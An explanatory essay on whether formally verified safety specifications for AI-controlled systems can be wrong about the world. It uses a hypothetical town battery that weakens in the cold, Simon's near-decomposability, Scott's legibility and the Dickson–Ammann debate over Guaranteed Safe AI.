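In category theory, a "commutative monad" is a structure in which the order of two steps doesn't matter unless one uses the result of the other. Mathematicians already had separate commutative monads for probability and for unquantified choice. According to ARIA's account of its March 2024 meeting, researchers had recently found one that combines the two.

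The best remaining argument for category theory is its breadth. Ammann points out that modellers already use many specialised languages, including differential equations, Petri nets and Markov processes, and that building any one of them into the tools would limit what people could model later. Contracts, Modelica and probabilistic programs each cover only part of what ARIA wants. This is a good reason to look for a common foundation, but it doesn't show that only category theory can provide one.

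Engineers also don't have to learn the theory to use its results. Dalrymple and colleagues want simplified world models that never rule out anything the detailed model allows. They call this a "sound abstraction" and note in a footnote that it has also been called "reverse simulation" and "oplax coalgebra morphism". A grid engineer can check that the town's coarse battery model allows everything the detailed one does without knowing what a coalgebra is.

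## Can a specification be easy to audit and still wrong about the world?

A specification can be easy to audit and still wrong about the world, because people can understand it without knowing whether it is true. Reading a specification, predicting its consequences and finding its errors mostly involve checking what it means, which a careful reader can do at a desk. Judging whether it fits the world is a separate task. Composable, typed parts mostly help readers check meaning. They also let an expert test one part at a time against reality, but those tests can't cover a cause of failure that the modellers left out.

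### A battery that is weaker in the cold

Suppose the town's battery can supply 3 megawatts at 20 °C but only 1.5 megawatts at −10 °C. Three specialists each review one part of the model:

- A battery engineer compares the limit of 3 megawatts with the manufacturer's tests, which were accurate but took place at 20 °C.
- A line engineer confirms that the lines can carry 10 megawatts, and that the load is demand plus the power the battery draws.
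- An analyst confirms from the town's records that demand reaches 12 megawatts on a cold evening.

Every part passes its check. The types match because the wires between the parts all carry megawatts, and the proof is valid because a battery that can supply 3 megawatts can cover the 2-megawatt shortfall. But on a real evening at −10 °C, the battery supplies 1.5 megawatts and the load is 10.5, because cold weather both weakens the battery and raises demand. The model has no variable for temperature, so none of the specialists had a statement about it to check.

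The battery engineer could have caught the problem by asking what the weather is like when the town needs the battery most. But that question was about customers, who were someone else's responsibility. People missed the unstated assumption behind Ariane 5's software in much the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every effect that matters to the safety specification. This is the right requirement, but nobody can confirm that a model meets it just by reading the model, because the list of effects that matter has to come from outside it.

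A 2024 post by the CyberCat Institute describes an economic model as a formal structure plus a subjective mapping from that structure to the world. The same prisoner's dilemma can describe two suspects in separate cells or two nuclear powers. A type checker examines only the structure, so it can't check whether the model fits the case. In debates about economic policy, people often argue more about that fit than about whether the model is consistent.

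The post also argues for composable models because modellers can start with a crude part and replace it with a better one later. This would help the town once somebody had noticed the problem. The engineer would add a temperature input to the battery's interface, and the model would be incomplete until someone connected that input to the weather.

Dalrymple warns in a 2024 thesis for ARIA that even a fully explainable model of crime or social outcomes can contain bias that is hard to notice, in its numbers and in its overall structure.

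### Does the world divide where the interfaces do?

Anyone who draws an interface between the battery and the customers assumes that the two affect each other only through it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a well-known account of when such an assumption is safe. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Such a system has two properties:

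- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way, for example through their averages.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest.

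The mathematics uses a table whose entry *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit. Simon writes that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have this structure, but that many natural ones do.

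Simon's explanation is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, while Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch by Simon's estimate, or about 2,000 times as long by an exact calculation. Evolution should likewise produce complex things much faster if they consist of stable parts. This is a good reason to expect organisms to divide into parts, but a weaker one to expect those parts to match a modeller's diagram.

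Whether a weak link is harmless depends on the period the proof covers. Suppose two rooms differ by 10 degrees, and heat flowing through the wall between them removes 1 percent of the remaining difference every hour. After an hour the difference is 9.9 degrees, so a model that ignores this heat flow is nearly right. After a day the difference is 7.9 degrees, and after a week it is 1.8 degrees.

The town could have a slow link of this kind between the battery and people's habits. Because the battery keeps the supply steady, households feel safe buying electric heaters, and the evening peak grows by 0.5 percent a month. No reviewer would see this in one evening's data, but after 17 months the peak has risen from 12 megawatts to just over 13, more than the lines and a fully charged battery can supply together. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar effect in which people may drive more aggressively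 around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so that earlier safety tests no longer apply.

Simon found an exception of this sort in economics. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and some overall averages, but consumers have strong links to most of the economy. Auditors should probably be most suspicious of interfaces with people on one side.

Some weak links between parts of a system matter immediately. Understanding Society's *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies causal non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. Suppose a town has two power lines that each switch off above 5 megawatts, and they share a load of 9.9 megawatts equally. If a small disturbance moves 0.1 megawatts from the first line to the second, the second carries 5.05 and switches off. The first line then has to carry all 9.9, almost twice its limit.

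Simon also points out that an outline preserves the relations among the main parts and within each part, but usually loses those between a detail of one part and a detail of another. The effect of cold on the town is a relation of this last kind, since it connects the chemistry inside the battery with the heaters inside people's homes. Simon leaves open how far the world is hierarchical, and how far it only looks that way because people fail to notice anything that isn't.

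### What officials lost when they made forests readable

Governments have long simplified things so that they can inspect them. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how officials replaced complicated local customs about land and names with standard categories that they could record centrally. Scott calls something "legible" when officials can easily survey and control it. A legible specification must also let a reader notice when it is wrong, which Scott's best-known example badly failed to do.

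In German scientific forestry, for example, states valued forests for their timber and overlooked the food, shelter, medicines and clothing they provided, according to Cato Unbound's summary of an essay by Scott. Foresters replaced varied old forests with rows of Norway spruce. *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, an online essay on the book, reports that the first planting was a triumph but production fell by 20 to 30 percent in the second. The foresters had removed fungi, insects and other plants that also mattered for timber.

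The town could repeat this mistake on a small scale. For years, a grid operator may have phoned the factory before every very cold night to ask it to delay the late shift. Demand records don't show these calls, although the calls are one reason demand never went above 12 megawatts. If the town replaces the operator with an AI controller and a verified model, the calls stop and the 12-megawatt limit no longer holds. Scott calls this kind of practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word. Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes his case for the "indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation" when events are unpredictable.

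Understanding Society explains that the disasters Scott studied involved not just simplification but also rulers with grand plans, the power to impose them and a public too weak to resist. Scott does not argue that all simplification fails, and he gives the modern beehive as an example of a legible design that works. Somebody studied bees first, then set the hive's frames exactly as far apart as the passages that bees leave open, so beekeepers can lift the frames out to inspect them.

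### Leaving people's behaviour open

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead listing what people might do, without giving probabilities.

This makes the model readable again, since "demand may be anything up to 12 megawatts" is a very short description of several thousand households. It also makes the model easier to get right, because a wide enough set will include what people really do. The cost is that the controller must be ready for everything in the set. If the battery works as the model describes, the town's choices look like this:

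| What customers might do in an evening | Charge the battery must hold in reserve | Charge left for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 megawatts for an hour | 2 megawatt-hours | 6 megawatt-hours |
| Up to 13 megawatts for an hour | 3 megawatt-hours | 5 megawatt-hours |
| Up to 13 megawatts for two and a half hours | 7.5 megawatt-hours | 0.5 megawatt-hours |
| Up to 13 megawatts for three hours | 9 megawatt-hours | No guarantee; the battery holds only 8 |
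| Up to 14 megawatts | Any amount | No guarantee; the battery supplies only 3 megawatts |

To get a usable guarantee, someone has to assume that people won't do certain things. That is again a claim about human behaviour, but it is short, and someone who knows the customers can dispute it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason to hope for accurate world models. The AI systems that people fear most would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. But the AI system's model might be a huge neural network that nobody can read. The system would also only need to predict the consequences of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose.

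### How small errors in the model add up

The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)^*n*, is unforgiving over many steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 percent confidence. The town's controller acts every five minutes, so 1,000 steps take about three and a half days. The true chance of safety may be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof gives no grounds for assuming that.

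The formula also depends on ε limiting the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, goes wrong with probability at most 0.001, the error chances over a thousand steps could add up to 1, and the proof would support no confidence in the result.

We can also run the calculation backwards to find how accurate the model must be. The town wants the risk of an overload to be at most 1 in 10,000 per day, and a day has 288 steps. So even if the proof rules out every overload in the model, the chance of a model error must be below about 1 in 3 million per step.

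Data alone could hardly confirm an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000 per day. By a standard rule of thumb, if you see no errors in *N* trials, you can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/*N*. The town would therefore need 30,000 days of records without an error, or about 82 years, and the grid would have to stay the same throughout. So ε will usually depend heavily on expert judgment, and the specialists who approved the battery would presumably have given a very low figure.

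### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety mostly concerns world models. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof applies to a model, and any model severely simplifies the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that a simple model can still be sound. A model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise and may be all the proof requires. Ammann calls this a "sound overapproximation" because it allows everything the world might do and probably more. Ammann's logic is right, but the proof now depends on the 50-degree bound being true. The town's model had a similar bound, 3 megawatts for the battery, which was false in the cold.

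Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and three extra springs in the simulation were a good enough substitute. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore good evidence that rough models can be useful, but no evidence that people can prove them sound.

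Dickson also argues that proofs about the physical world require detailed data about its starting state. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need such data. This answer is convincing for electricity, because the town doesn't need to know which kettles are on at six o'clock if it has a reliable limit on total demand. It is less convincing for biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

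The two disagree most sharply about viruses. Dickson holds that predicting how dangerous a new virus is requires simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes to compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Ammann also answers, estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

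In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes replacing the model of the human body with a list of harmless DNA sequences. A safety board would draw up the list, and the synthesis machine would provably make only the sequences on it. The board would still have to identify the harmless sequences correctly.

Human psychology may be even harder to bound. One commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of it. Another suggests assuming that messages below a certain length can't manipulate people, but admits that nobody knows what that length should be.

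Dickson warns against generalising from software, which is a much easier case. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely. Ammann accepts that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones the programme needs, and expects AI assistants to speed up modelling by suggesting changes and finding surprising consequences. Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with models. AI systems have since become extremely good at proofs, but somebody still has to take the measurements that a model depends on, such as what the battery supplies at −10 °C.

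Finally, Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough with a simpler backup controller. Every five minutes, the verifier would check only that the backup could still keep the town safe after the AI controller's next moves. Over two steps, a model with an error rate of 0.001 per step supports 99.8 percent confidence. But if the verifier repeats the check for 1,000 steps with the same model, confidence over the whole period falls back to about 37 percent. Short guarantees reduce the overall risk only if new measurements correct the model along the way.

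Ammann therefore wants software that monitors the running system and switches to the backup when the data no longer fit the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That objection is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The greater difficulty is that the monitor may detect a problem too late. Zou notes that a self-driving car must detect when conditions move outside its tested limits and also assess how this affects safety. A monitor in the town might detect the weak battery only at six o'clock on a freezing evening, when no backup controller could help. A short test discharge that afternoon would have given the factory time to cut back.

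Ammann sets much the same limits on the approach as Dalrymple did for ARIA's first applications, including power grids and supply chains but excluding chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's argument is stronger for a town's grid. Dickson's doubts still apply to viruses and human psychology, because nobody has shown a bound for either that is both sound and narrow enough to use.

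### Fixing a language instead of a list

If modellers keep leaving things out, it seems unwise to fix in advance what a model may contain. Dalrymple's thesis supports this point with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs and lost to general methods that used more computing power, as happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. He concludes that the world is endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

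Dalrymple answers that ARIA would develop a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems can write many different models. It would not write down an ontology, meaning a list of the kinds of things that exist and how they can be related. Differential equations are an example of such a framework, because modellers can use them to describe both batteries and viruses, but the equations don't specify whether the world contains either.

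A general language answers part of Sutton's objection because an engineer can add temperature to it later. A fixed list with no entry for temperature would have made the town's mistake permanent. Ammann adds that Sutton's lesson favours learning and search, which AI modelling assistants use.

But Sutton was writing about what to build into AI agents, and he wanted them to make discoveries themselves rather than contain what people have already discovered. An audited world model is largely a record of those human discoveries. More computing power can produce more of the model, but the number of experts who check it against the world doesn't grow as fast. Using a general language also wouldn't lead an engineer to consider the effect of cold on a battery. Differential equations can describe how a battery weakens at −10 °C, but an engineer would write them only after suspecting the effect or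 seeing it in a test.
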